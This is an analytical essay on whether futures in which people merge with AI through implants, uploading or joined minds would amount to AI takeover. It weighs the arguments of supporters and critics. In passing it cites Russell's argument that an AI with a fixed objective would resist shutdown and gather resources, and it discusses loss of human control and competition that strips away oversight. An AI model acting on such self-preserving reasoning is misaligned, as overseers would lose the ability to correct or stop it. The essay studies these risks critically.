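# Human–AI merger: would futures in which people merge with AI count as AI takeover?

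## What merging with AI could mean

In a human–AI merger, a human mind and an artificial intelligence would be joined so closely that they think and act as one system. A mind with both human and AI parts is called a hybrid. Merger differs from augmentation, in which technology raises a person's abilities but the person remains the one who acts. Nobody has yet merged with an AI. Proposals include linking a living brain to a computer with implants, replacing brain tissue piece by piece, and running a copy of someone's brain as software. Some supporters, including founders of AI companies, see merger as a way for people to keep control of a world with machines more intelligent than they are, while critics think people would give up that control by merging.

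AI takeover ordinarily means that AI systems come to hold most power in place of humans. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a gradual route, in which people leave more and more decisions to AI systems until those systems are hard to replace, and a sudden one, in which the systems rapidly become far more numerous or more intelligent. Writers disagree about whether takeover also requires a seizure of power, but both routes involve humans who lose power and separate machines that gain it. Merger would combine the two parties. Suppose that a woman whose thinking runs partly in a computer becomes president. We could not tell from her election alone whether a human had kept power or a machine had gained it. That would depend on what each part of her does, which differs considerably between forms of merger.

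### The forms of merger

The loosest form is constant reliance on an external AI. Nothing physical connects the two. The person asks by voice or keyboard, and reads or hears the answer. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider worked out a division of labour for this kind of partnership when most computers still ran one prepared job at a time. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, left people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. He had kept a record of his own working hours in 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: hunting for information, calculating, plotting graphs. (He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.)

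A machine that takes over only those hours leaves the thinking to the person, which is plainly augmentation. An AI that also proposes the hypotheses and ranks the options does some of what Licklider reserved for people, even if the hardware connecting them is the same. As the AI does more of this work, the person may eventually contribute little except her consent. Whether to call the result a merger is partly a matter of taste, since she can still stop using the machine.

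In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal counted clothes, spectacles and even the stone in an ape-ancestor's hand as additions to the human body, but he thought the decisive step would come when people put foreign matter inside living tissue. A brain–computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both, and an implanted one takes the step Bernal described. Some BCIs sit outside the skull, but proposals for merger mostly involve electrodes that touch nerve cells and are connected to an AI.

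Much depends on whether the device can write to the brain as well as read from it. If it only reads, the AI can work out from nerve activity what a person wants to say or do and help her do it, but its answers still reach her through her eyes and ears, so she can recognise them as coming from outside. A device that also writes could bypass the senses. A suggestion might then feel like a hunch or a memory, and she might be unable to tell it from her own, though present devices are far from carrying anything so rich. In either case her brain stays whole and keeps working as before, with the AI adding to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey several proposals, including one by the computer scientist Peter Turney to link an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains) directly to a human brain, so that the two meld into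 one entity. Their survey also covers the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treats BCIs as the first stage of a longer process that continues with microscopic robots inside the brain and ends with people leaving their brains behind.

Replacing parts of the brain goes further than adding a BCI because it removes brain tissue. The brain would, in principle, still work if an implant were taken out, but a person cannot do without an artificial part that has replaced tissue and connects to the neighbouring neurons. In the simplest version, the new part copies the old one by taking in the signals that the lost cells would have received and sending out the signals that they would have sent. The mind carries on as before, on partly different material. Bernal expected artificial living matter to take over "inferior functions" such as memory and reflexes, and he asserted that even exchanging a brain cell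 for a synthetic device would not break the continuity of consciousness. He offered no argument for this large assumption.

A replacement part that only copies what the old part did is hardly an AI. It counts as one when it does more than the old part, or does the same work differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast two ways of extending a brain. If the extension is built on the brain's own architecture and integrates gradually, the person might stay roughly human-like and keep her values. If the brain is instead connected to programs very unlike it, they could substantially change how the original brain works. In this second kind of hybrid, the human part is the remaining tissue and the habits and memories it still holds, and each further operation leaves less of it.

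Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer, so no biological tissue has to remain. The resulting mind is called an upload. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests two ways to make one. Surgeons could keep replacing parts of the brain with chips or, as he thinks more likely, technicians could make a detailed three-dimensional map of a brain's network of neurons and run the same computational structure on a powerful machine. If the copy works, the upload thinks as the original person did, though whether it *is* that person is a separate dispute. An upload therefore has no AI part at the outset, at least if "AI" means a mind that engineers designed.

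Because an upload would run on computer hardware, it would not age and could keep backups. A faster computer would make it think faster. Bostrom gives the example of an upload that lives through a year of subjective time in one hour, a speed-up of nearly nine thousand times. An upload could also make any number of copies of itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that uploads could edit their own source code and test the changes on copies, going back to the unmodified version if a change turned out badly.

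An upload that kept modifying itself in this way, for example by adding a planning module or removing a source of distraction, might eventually become a posthuman, a being descended or developed from humans but with capacities far beyond any present human's. It might even become a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. By then, there may be no clear way to tell which parts are human and which are AI. Unlike a brain and its implant, both would be software, and the added modules may have rewritten the inherited ones.

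The last form links several brains and AI systems into one mind. Bernal thought this could follow from the BCI, because anyone who can connect a nerve ending to an electrical device can also connect it, by wire or radio, to a brain cell in another person. People would at first use such links to exchange thoughts while working together, then leave them open for longer and longer, "until they functioned as a dual or multiple organism". Bernal thought the members would keep some individuality, because the cells within each brain would still be more densely connected to one another than to cells in other brains. When a member died, a new one would replace it, and the group would already share most of the dead member's memories. He also expected a hierarchy in which some minds specialised in sensing and others made sure the rest functioned properly.

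Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more recent version, in which artificial connections join several brains much as natural ones join the two hemispheres of a single brain. They think most humans might eventually cease to be distinct people in any real sense. Bernal's compound mind had only human members. If AI systems joined it, they might hold the shared memory, route signals between members, or settle conflicts among them, while the humans kept supplying perceptions, wishes and judgements. Decisions would then result from interactions among all the parts, and might be ones that no member would have made alone.

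### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Most of these proposals belong to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Critical posthumanism is a separate movement in the humanities that rejects the picture of the human as a self-contained, autonomous subject. Much of the confusion between the two comes from the word "posthuman", which both use. To a transhumanist, a posthuman is a possible future being with a longer life and a more powerful mind than ours. Critical posthumanists use the word for a different way of thinking about people as they are now, already dependent on tools, other species and one another, with or without implants. Transhumanists often keep the picture that critical posthumanists reject, of an individual who owns her mind and chooses to improve it.

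### How the idea developed

Bernal's book was part of To-Day and To-Morrow, a British series of short books, many of them about the future. *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, a web history, credits the series with the first serious thought experiments about cyborgs and networked minds. Bernal imagined that people would live for sixty to a hundred and twenty years in ordinary bodies. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to mechanical senses and limbs. He thought this, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening.

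He also asked what would become of everyone else. The people who changed themselves would be scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population. The rest, prosperous and at peace, might be content to let them proceed, and would notice that something terrifying had happened only when it was too late to act. Bernal imagined the altered minority moving into space and keeping the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants did not know they were in one. For the time being, he thought, the scientists' sense of solidarity with other people was an obstacle to this. Bernal's story has no AI, but ordinary humans still lose control of the future to beings who used to be human.

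The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, the first Director-General of UNESCO, imagined a milder change. In his essay "Transhumanism", Huxley (1957) proposed that word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. He wanted all of humanity to do so, whereas Bernal had foreseen a split, and he described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The modern movement came later. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the history of the word, traces its present sense to the philosopher Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute.

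Licklider's 1960 paper described the computer as a partner. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it covers cases like the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. He hoped that within a few years people would couple "human brains and computing machines" very tightly, and he distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", the machine only helps a human operator, who supplies all the direction. In "humanly extended machines", people help the machine, mainly by doing the jobs that engineers have found no way to automate.

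Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He thought those years would be the most creative in intellectual history.

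In *The Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed other routes besides an AI project. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the natural human intellect, or, as he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. He called this kind of path "intelligence amplification". On this account, merged humans are one of the things that could end the human era.

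### Co-evolution, fusion and replacement

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2020) sorts possible futures into three kinds. "Fusion" covers the futures that Kurzweil predicts, in which people join their minds to AI through brain implants and later upload themselves, so that the distinction between biological and nonbiological machines effectively disappears. "Replacement" covers futures in which software improves itself so fast that it leaves biological humans behind. In the milder versions, humans become irrelevant; in the most violent, which Pearce takes from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, machines defeat humans in a war that kills billions. In "co-evolution", the future Pearce expects, people stay biological. They use ever better AI as a tool to edit their own genes and brains, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to make better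 editing tools. Their posthuman successors would be their biological descendants.

Pearce thinks fusion and replacement are unlikely because he doubts that digital computers can ever have unified conscious minds, though he allows that some "cyborgification" is plausible and perhaps inevitable. His categories can be used without sharing that doubt. Reliance on an external AI fits most easily under co-evolution, while full-blown implants and uploading are fusion. But the categories sort futures by how minds come to be built, whereas takeover depends on who holds power. A future could count as fusion because of its technology, yet be hard to distinguish from replacement if the human part of each mind had nothing to decide.

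### Three test cases

Three imagined cases help show where people disagree. Each is simpler than any real future would be and specifies only some of the facts.

In the implant case, a BCI connects a citizen's brain to an AI that does most of her reasoning. It compares job offers, works through the arguments before an election, and drafts what she is about to say. She can override any of its conclusions, and when she does, her decision stands. The case does not specify how often she overrides the AI, or whether she can still follow its reasoning well enough to know when to override it.

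In the upload case, uploads hold most of the power across a whole society. They run the large firms and governments and control most of the computers. Each began as a working copy of a particular human brain and has since rewritten itself many times. Biological humans are still alive, but little of importance depends on them. No AI built from scratch holds any office. It is unclear how much of the original people survives in the uploads, or whether the biological humans ever agreed to the arrangement.

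In the joined-mind case, many people have linked their brains with one another and with an AI. Together they form one mind, with a single set of plans, that decides as a whole. Human thoughts feed into every decision, but members have no vote or veto and cannot leave. They may all have joined willingly, and if asked, they might all say they are glad they did, although the answer would come from the joined mind.

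## The view that merging keeps humans in power

Supporters of merger often present it as self-defence. They expect AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, and they doubt that people could then govern those systems from outside. Someone who had become part of such a system might still have a say in what it did. The best-known supporters are Ray Kurzweil; Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink; Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain; and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. They disagree about a good deal, but their case has roughly this form:

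1. People will build AI far more intelligent than any human, and nobody can reliably prevent it.
2. If humans and this AI remain separate, and both want something that only one of them can have, they will come into conflict, and the humans will probably lose.
3. If humans are part of the superintelligence, there is no second party for them to lose to.
4. The other likely futures are worse for humans.

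So merging is the best outcome available.

### The premises

Altman's short 2017 essay *The Merge* comes closest to giving the whole argument in one place. He bases the first premise on the claim that if the laws of physics allow a scientific advance, someone eventually makes it. Ball gives a political reason for the same premise in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so to enforce a hard limit on AI, governments would have to be ready to use force anywhere in the world, with far more surveillance than there is now. He suspects that we will take the risk instead, at least for now.

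In the second premise, Altman expects conflict if two species both want to be dominant, which leaves open why a machine would want that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who does not support merger, gives a reason in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell argues that a machine with any fixed objective will fail to reach it if someone switches the machine off. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore protect itself and gather resources as steps towards almost any goal, even without pride or malice.

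The third premise is the most important. Musk explained it by comparison with the brain in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 blog post. Hunger and anger arise in the limbic system, while the cortex does most of our deliberate thinking, but a hungry person still says "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk wants AI to become a further layer, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system. The comparison suits his argument because the cortex is much better at planning than the limbic system, yet people use it largely to get the food, safety and company that the older parts of the brain make them want. An AI layer might likewise be far more intelligent than the rest of a person and still work for her.

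Buterin defends the fourth premise by elimination in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours about his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). A superintelligent AI might kill everyone, or people might survive but end up under a totalitarian government. If they avoid both, they might still live as pets, safe and well fed but with no say over the future. He thinks competition pushes towards this last outcome, because people who hand all decisions to the machines will beat those who don't. He also thinks superintelligence is going to run the world either way, so the remaining choice is whether that superintelligence is AI or human. He put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at only about 8 or 9 per cent, so his case for merging does not depend on expecting AI to kill us, but it does depend a good deal on how bad one thinks it would be to live as a pet.

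Because the conclusion is comparative, a critic can refute it only by showing either that a better future is achievable or that merging would not deliver what its supporters expect. Pointing out that merging would be dangerous or unpleasant is not enough, because Musk and Altman could agree.

### How the supporters differ

Kurzweil's case for merging is the least defensive of the five. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as Fortune (2026) recounts, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He returned to the theme in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects the brain to gain artificial extensions gradually, so no single day would mark the change from human to machine. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that at an event that September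 Kurzweil said the aim is "ultimately" to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that devices outside the body slow down our access to AI. He also said the point of being human is to go to greater frontiers and expand who we are. Someone who shares that ambition has a reason to merge even if AI poses no threat.

Musk's argument concerns bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a machine each second. A phone already gives its owner access to enormous computing power, but she has to use it by typing with two thumbs. Musk told Wait But Why that if the link stays this slow, the AI will act on its own because people will be too slow to talk to. He thinks that the more separate it is from us, the more likely it is to turn on us. On this view, whether a person and an AI are one party or two is a matter of degree, and engineers can bring them closer to being one by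 building a faster link.

A faster link would not make the brain itself any faster. According to the post, Musk granted this when it was pointed out to him, and claimed only that raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help and was a step in the right direction. The amount of information that crosses a link also does not show which side decides what to do with it. The same post describes a hacker who uses a brain interface to change someone's vote without her ever finding out, which would require a very good connection.

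Musk also wants the technology spread widely. He imagines billions of human–AI pairs making decisions about the future together, so that no single one can dominate. Whether such a balance would last depends on how fast the members improve. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if separate AIs all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their abilities stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small relative lead widens. The same applies to merged people. Suppose each mind improves at a rate proportional to the square of its present ability, and one starts at 1.1 and another at 1. When the second reaches 10, the first has reached 110, so a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one. With a lead that large, the billions of others may no longer provide much of a check.

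Altman has the loosest idea of what a merge is. In his 2017 essay, it could mean electrodes in the brain or all of us becoming very close friends with a chatbot. But a friendship leaves two parties in place, so it would not satisfy the third premise. He also thought the merge had begun some years earlier, citing as evidence that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. This is odd support for merging, because if these are its early stages, people have so far been losing control through it. Altman did warn that unless humans work out what a successful merge looks like, they might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system).

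By the time of *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes the merge as something that "happens slowly", while many people go on living much as they do now and some decide to "plug in". His plan for safety is that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as reliably getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The essay lists high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces among the things that rapid AI-driven science might produce by about 2035. If alignment is solved before people merge with AI, merging cannot be what makes AI safe.

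His company, OpenAI, has remained interested. Its January announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), describes brain–computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI", though interaction, again, involves two parties. In July, according to Fortune, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he had been thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI.

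Buterin cares most about agency. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said that life under benevolent machines did not sound so horrible, since as a child he had enjoyed himself without understanding what the adults were doing. Buterin answered that many people would clearly rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and gave the example of people who make tens of millions of dollars and do not retire. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news and that plenty of others are happy with a quiet family life. Buterin accepted that people vary. This is a weakness in the fourth premise, because a future in which humans are pets would be a disaster for some people but perhaps comfortable for others. Still, as Wiblin noted, the minority who cannot bear it may be enough to make merging happen.

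Buterin expressed the same concern in 2026. In February, ForkLog reported that he had criticized a developer who claimed to have made an AI agent that earns its own money, improves itself and copies itself. Buterin warned that as AI grows more powerful, projects like this raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". In May he returned to human agency, and to the danger of relying on AI too much, in the conversation *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

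In Hyperdimensional, Ball calls for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" because he doubts that unaided people could keep up with the amount of information and invention he expects AI to produce. Most of what he describes is augmentation rather than merger. He thinks, and hopes, that people may need nothing more invasive than headphones or headbands that pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull, or perhaps only a breakthrough in user interface design. His model is writing, which changed how people reason without surgery. He admits that nobody knows whether the devices would let us keep pace, but thinks humans may well lose their primacy if we do not try.

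Ball also wants people to be free to refuse, but he worries that this may be impossible. Altman, too, expects many people not to plug in. The third premise holds only for those who merge. Everyone else would still face a second party, which would now include the people who had merged. Bernal anticipated this in 1929, when he imagined his altered minority keeping the rest of humanity in a zoo.

### Competing, sharing goals and staying the same person

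People who defend merger tend to conflate three claims: that merged humans could compete with AI systems that have no human part, that the AI in a merger would share the human's goals, and that those who merged would still be themselves. Any of these could be true while the others were false, so treating evidence for one as evidence for all makes the case for merging look much stronger than it is.

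In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin disputed the claim about competition by comparing a human–AI hybrid to an aircraft built around a living bird. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build one, because the bird could only slow it down. He told Buterin that the pressures driving firms and countries to adopt AI would likewise drive them to drop the human from the hybrid. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify. He said success often depends on politics, and that evolution has equipped humans for alliances, signalling and deception. He added that developers already build AI around humans, since they train it on enormous amounts of human-made text and video.

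The reply about politics is the better of the two. Developers needed human data to train the AI, but the finished system can use what it learned with no human attached. Social skill would give the human part a lasting role if machines could not acquire it. Buterin did not claim to know that they couldn't, and he acknowledged that competition might change this in the long run.

A recent graduate who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Strad states the claim about shared goals most plainly: if the AI is part of us, its motives will be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad calls this speculation and asks whether a connection to a superintelligence would give us full control of it. Buterin's more modest hope is that people who give feedback at each step of a decision will have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, which would make it less likely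 to do something nobody wanted.

Neither reason shows that a physical connection would align an AI's goals with a person's. Russell follows Bostrom in holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A self-driving car, for example, does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. By the same reasoning, wiring an AI to a brain will not make it drop a wrong objective. Engineers could perhaps build an AI layer whose only objective is to serve the wants it finds in its owner's brain, but then they would have solved the alignment problem for that machine, and the implant would add only a better way of finding out what the owner wants.

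Goals can also come to match for the wrong reason, because the person's have shifted towards the AI's. Russell gives the example of a social media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by changing what its users prefer. In the implant case, the AI does most of the citizen's reasoning. If they agree about everything after ten years, the AI may have learned to serve her, or her preferences may equally have moved towards whatever it was built to maximise. She would report that they share the same goals in either case.

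Musk's evidence that people would remain themselves is about how merging would feel. He told Wait But Why that the added layer would not be something "you offload to, it's you". The post's writer tried hard to imagine this and one night felt that he understood it, but by the next day he was again picturing a conversation with something else. A part can also feel like one's own without being so, as the example of the vote-changing hacker shows.

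The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, doubts both that hybrids could compete and that people would remain themselves. He argues that a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand, and that to go further, surgeons would have to rewire every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. A light connection would therefore leave a person intact but give her little advantage over someone with a good phone, while one deep enough to let her keep up with AI would put her identity in doubt. Supporters of merging need there to be a depth in between at which a hybrid is both competitive and recognisably the same person, and they have not shown that there is one, though there may be.

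### Russell's objection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that if people need brain surgery merely to survive a technology they created, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He objects to creating an avoidable need for implants, not to implants themselves.

The objection targets the fourth premise by adding a future that the supporters leave out. Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that humans have specified. We cannot specify such objectives completely and correctly, so a powerful enough machine will do harm in pursuing them. He proposes replacing the standard model. If developers built machines that did not pursue such objectives, the conflict in the second premise would lose its main cause, and people could keep their AI without altering their brains.

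The usual reply is that nobody can stop the technology. Musk said in 2015 that he thought "we shouldn't build it". By 2017 he told Wait But Why that he had tried to sound the alarm for quite a while, to no effect, and would try to help develop AI well instead. This doesn't answer Russell, who is not asking anyone to stop. A 2020 TechTalks review of his book *Human Compatible* quotes him on how much would be lost by banning AI research. The reply becomes a serious answer to Russell if the claim is instead that nobody can make every developer in the world adopt a safer design, and that one careless developer might be enough.

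But merging has the same problem. If nobody can stop a careless developer from building a dangerous AI, nobody can stop one from building an AI with no human in it. Wiblin asked Buterin whether the world could really ban pure AI and insist on hybrids at all times, which seemed to him very difficult. Governments able to enforce such a rule could presumably also enforce Russell's redesign, or a delay, and then no one would need to merge. Without enforcement, merged people would have to be capable enough to hold their own against unmerged AI, so the argument again depends on the claim that they could compete. The first premise, which makes merging look necessary, also makes it much harder for merging to work. Altman seems to have noticed this tension. He wrote that the process probably cannot be stopped, but ended the same essay by calling for worldwide coordination.

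Supporters' best answer is that merging needs less coordination than a ban or a redesign, because people might choose it for their own benefit. Wait But Why describes this as Musk's general method. He sells an electric car that people want, because pleading with society to burn less carbon does little. An implant that made its owner cleverer could spread in the same way, without a treaty. That would explain how billions of people might come to merge, but not why merged humans should be a match for an AI that isn't merged with a human.

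### Who would sell the merger

Several of these advocates stand to make money from merging. Musk believes that merging with machines is the only way to keep up with AI, as Fortune summarises his position, and he founded Neuralink in 2016 to make the implants. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* (Abdullahi, 2025), and OpenAI has invested in it. Kurzweil advises Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get particles into the brain through the nose. Altman's case is the most striking because OpenAI, which calls itself a superintelligence research company, is building the technology that merging is meant to protect people from and also has a stake in a company working on merging.

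This is a reason to be careful with claims we have to take on their word, such as how soon a device will be ready or how safe it will be. In 2017 Musk thought healthy people would be using brain interfaces in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators. Nine years later, Oreskovic put the number of people with Neuralink implants at roughly a dozen, and described them as patients. The claim that nobody can stop superhuman AI needs particular care when it comes from people building it, because it is partly a forecast of what they intend to do.

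Their financial interests do not make the argument invalid, and people can hold the view without having a product to sell. Ball says he endorses no particular company or technology. Buterin would prefer that a security-minded open-source movement, rather than closed companies, lead the work on brain interfaces, because the devices would read from and write to people's minds.

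## The view that merging only delays the loss of control

Some writers think merging would only delay people's loss of control, even if it worked as its supporters hope, with safe implants and an AI layer that serves its owner and leaves her feeling like herself. One argument is that the human part of a hybrid would become its slowest part, so competition would push people to bypass it. Another is that competition would favour minds that care less and less about what humans value. This argument applies even to uploads with no AI part.

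### The human part becomes the slow part

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) describes the control problem as keeping humanity safely in control while it benefits from an intelligence superior to its own. He concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and he does not think merging would change this. The brain stays constant while the AI keeps improving, so the human component adds less and less to what the hybrid can do, until someone removes it. The removal can be explicit, when a firm builds its next system without a human in it, or effective, when the human stays connected but approves whatever the AI proposes. The citizen in the implant case might lose control in this second way, able to override any conclusion but never doing so.

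The pressure to drop human checks comes from the time they take. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a machine needs 0.01 seconds for each, and a person takes 10 seconds to check one. Without checks, the task takes 10 seconds. If the person checks one step in a hundred, it takes 110 seconds, and if she checks every step, it takes 10,010 seconds, or nearly three hours. A rival who drops the checks therefore finishes eleven times as fast as someone who checks one step in a hundred, and about a thousand times as fast as someone who checks them all.

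If engineers then make the machine ten times faster, the unchecked task takes 1 second, while the task with one check in a hundred still takes 101. The rival's lead grows from elevenfold to about a hundredfold, although the person works as well as before. Musk's faster link would save her some time on reading and answering, but none on thinking.

People have already left some fast decisions to machines, without any implants. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite trading algorithms that buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. They also describe automatic missile defense systems whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They expect autonomous systems to take over more decisions wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters, because a side that insists on human approval loses to one that doesn't.

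But the calculation leaves out the mistakes that checking is meant to catch. An article in The Conversation, written in reply to Musk, describes a hypothetical airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces a day. Changing a picture by less than 1 per cent can make some image-recognition systems mistake a person for a bicycle, but it might not fool the guard. While machines have weaknesses like this, a hybrid may do better by keeping the human involved.

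Whether human checks are worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. Suppose that a failure only means running the task again, and that checking one step in a hundred prevents every failure, an assumption that favours checking. The unchecked machine can make eleven attempts in the time the checked one takes to make one, so it is faster on average unless it fails more than about 91 per cent of the time. If a failure could lose a war or bankrupt a firm, checking would be worthwhile at far lower failure rates. Competition will therefore probably remove human checks first where mistakes do little harm, and from high-stakes decisions only as machines become more reliable. According to the article, machines are likely to keep improving until there may be little reason to include humans.

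Hugo de Garis makes a similar argument, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. He thinks merging computers with humans would be pointless because a computer could have far more processing power than a brain. The biological part would be insignificant, and the resulting mind would hardly differ from a pure AI. This could happen quickly. If the artificial part started with as much processing power as the brain and doubled every two years, then after twenty years the brain would supply one part in 1,025 of the total processing power.

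Kurzweil, the most enthusiastic supporter of merging, accepts this argument. The same survey reports him as saying that direct links between brains and computers would keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades. This helps explain why he treats such links as a stage on the way to uploading, and it means that people who want to stop at implants cannot cite him for support.

### Can a slow owner control a fast firm?

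The human part of a hybrid could do little of the processing and still keep much of the control. The owner of a large firm does almost none of its work and understands only some of it, yet she can decide what the firm is for and replace its managers. The human part might likewise set the goals and leave the steps to the AI. A task of a million steps would take the machine in the example 10,000 seconds, and a single human check at the end would add 10 seconds, or 0.1 per cent. Competition makes it hard for the human to check every step, but a few large decisions would slow the hybrid very little.

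This reply works only if a few large decisions are enough to keep control. The owner must be able to tell from the results whether the firm is serving her, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that people would often manage this with a very capable AI. Even someone who formally makes the final decision may lack the time, motivation or confidence to verify what the AI recommends. The owner must also be able to enforce her decisions. In an ordinary firm, the courts and the police will help her remove managers who refuse to leave. If hybrids run those institutions too, and their human parts are no better informed than she is, she can rely on that help less.

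Some writers would rely on property rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that we should care less about the goals of AI systems and more about whether they obey the law. Retired people no longer produce anything, yet younger people don't band together to take their savings. Humanity might similarly retire on a small fraction of a much larger stock of wealth. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that a sufficiently clever AI could respect every property right and still leave people with almost nothing, by talking them into a series of bad trades. This worry is greater for merged people, because the AI would supply the reasoning they used to judge each trade.

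The survey also mentions the fate of British working horses. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, because the most anyone would pay for their work no longer covered their feed. The comparison is good for people who live by their work but weaker for people who own assets, since the horses owned nothing.

Another reply is that an extension built like a brain might leave its owner's values intact, and would need less supervision because it would share her goals. This assumes that copying the brain's design doesn't reduce performance much. If a program quite unlike a brain does the same work faster, the person with the brain-like extension loses the contract even though she keeps her values. Even small differences from the brain's design could matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick for the possibility that people with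 implants would develop "cyborg values" of their own.

Uploading addresses the argument about speed more directly, by removing the slow part, the biological brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading to other ways of enhancing people partly for this reason. In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) treats all-pervasive competition as part of the case for moving minds off biological brains. In the worked example, an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain needs 0.01 seconds for a check. If it checks every step, the task takes 20 seconds instead of 10. If it checks one step in a hundred, checking adds 1 per cent to the time.

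These figures assume that an upload can gain speed as easily as an AI can, which may not be true. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that engineers have to make an ordinary AI modifiable to keep the project manageable, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be easy to modify. Uploads might therefore arrive first and still fall behind AI systems built later.

### Streamlining

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomes machine successors, expected uploads to fall behind for another reason. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec 1992) describes a future where uploads and AI programs live side by side in a vast computer network and trade their work for memory and computing time. A human mind needs some kind of body to stay sane, so an upload has to run a simulated body in simulated surroundings. It also has to turn everything it deals with into familiar objects, such as books for data and gold coins for accounts.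 Moravec compares the upload to someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

He estimates that a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits, and supposes that the body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without most of this. A few uploads might make a living from art with a human flavour, but the rest would have a strong reason to cut back.

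They could do so in small steps. An upload might first replace its simulated body and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses with a simpler program that produces roughly the same experience. If it was still too slow, it might buy better programs from the AIs to replace some of its innermost mental processes. Each change would make the upload more competitive and might seem harmless by itself. Moravec thinks the resulting mind, however wonderful, could no longer count as human in any sense.

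Moravec assumes that the human features use resources without being useful, which may be wrong. Buterin, for example, replied that a human mind helps with political alliances and bargaining. But this reply works only if the useful human abilities can't be separated from the ones that use a lot of resources. An upload that could delete its sense of smell and keep its talent for bargaining would still have a reason to start deleting its human features.

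### How competition could select against human values

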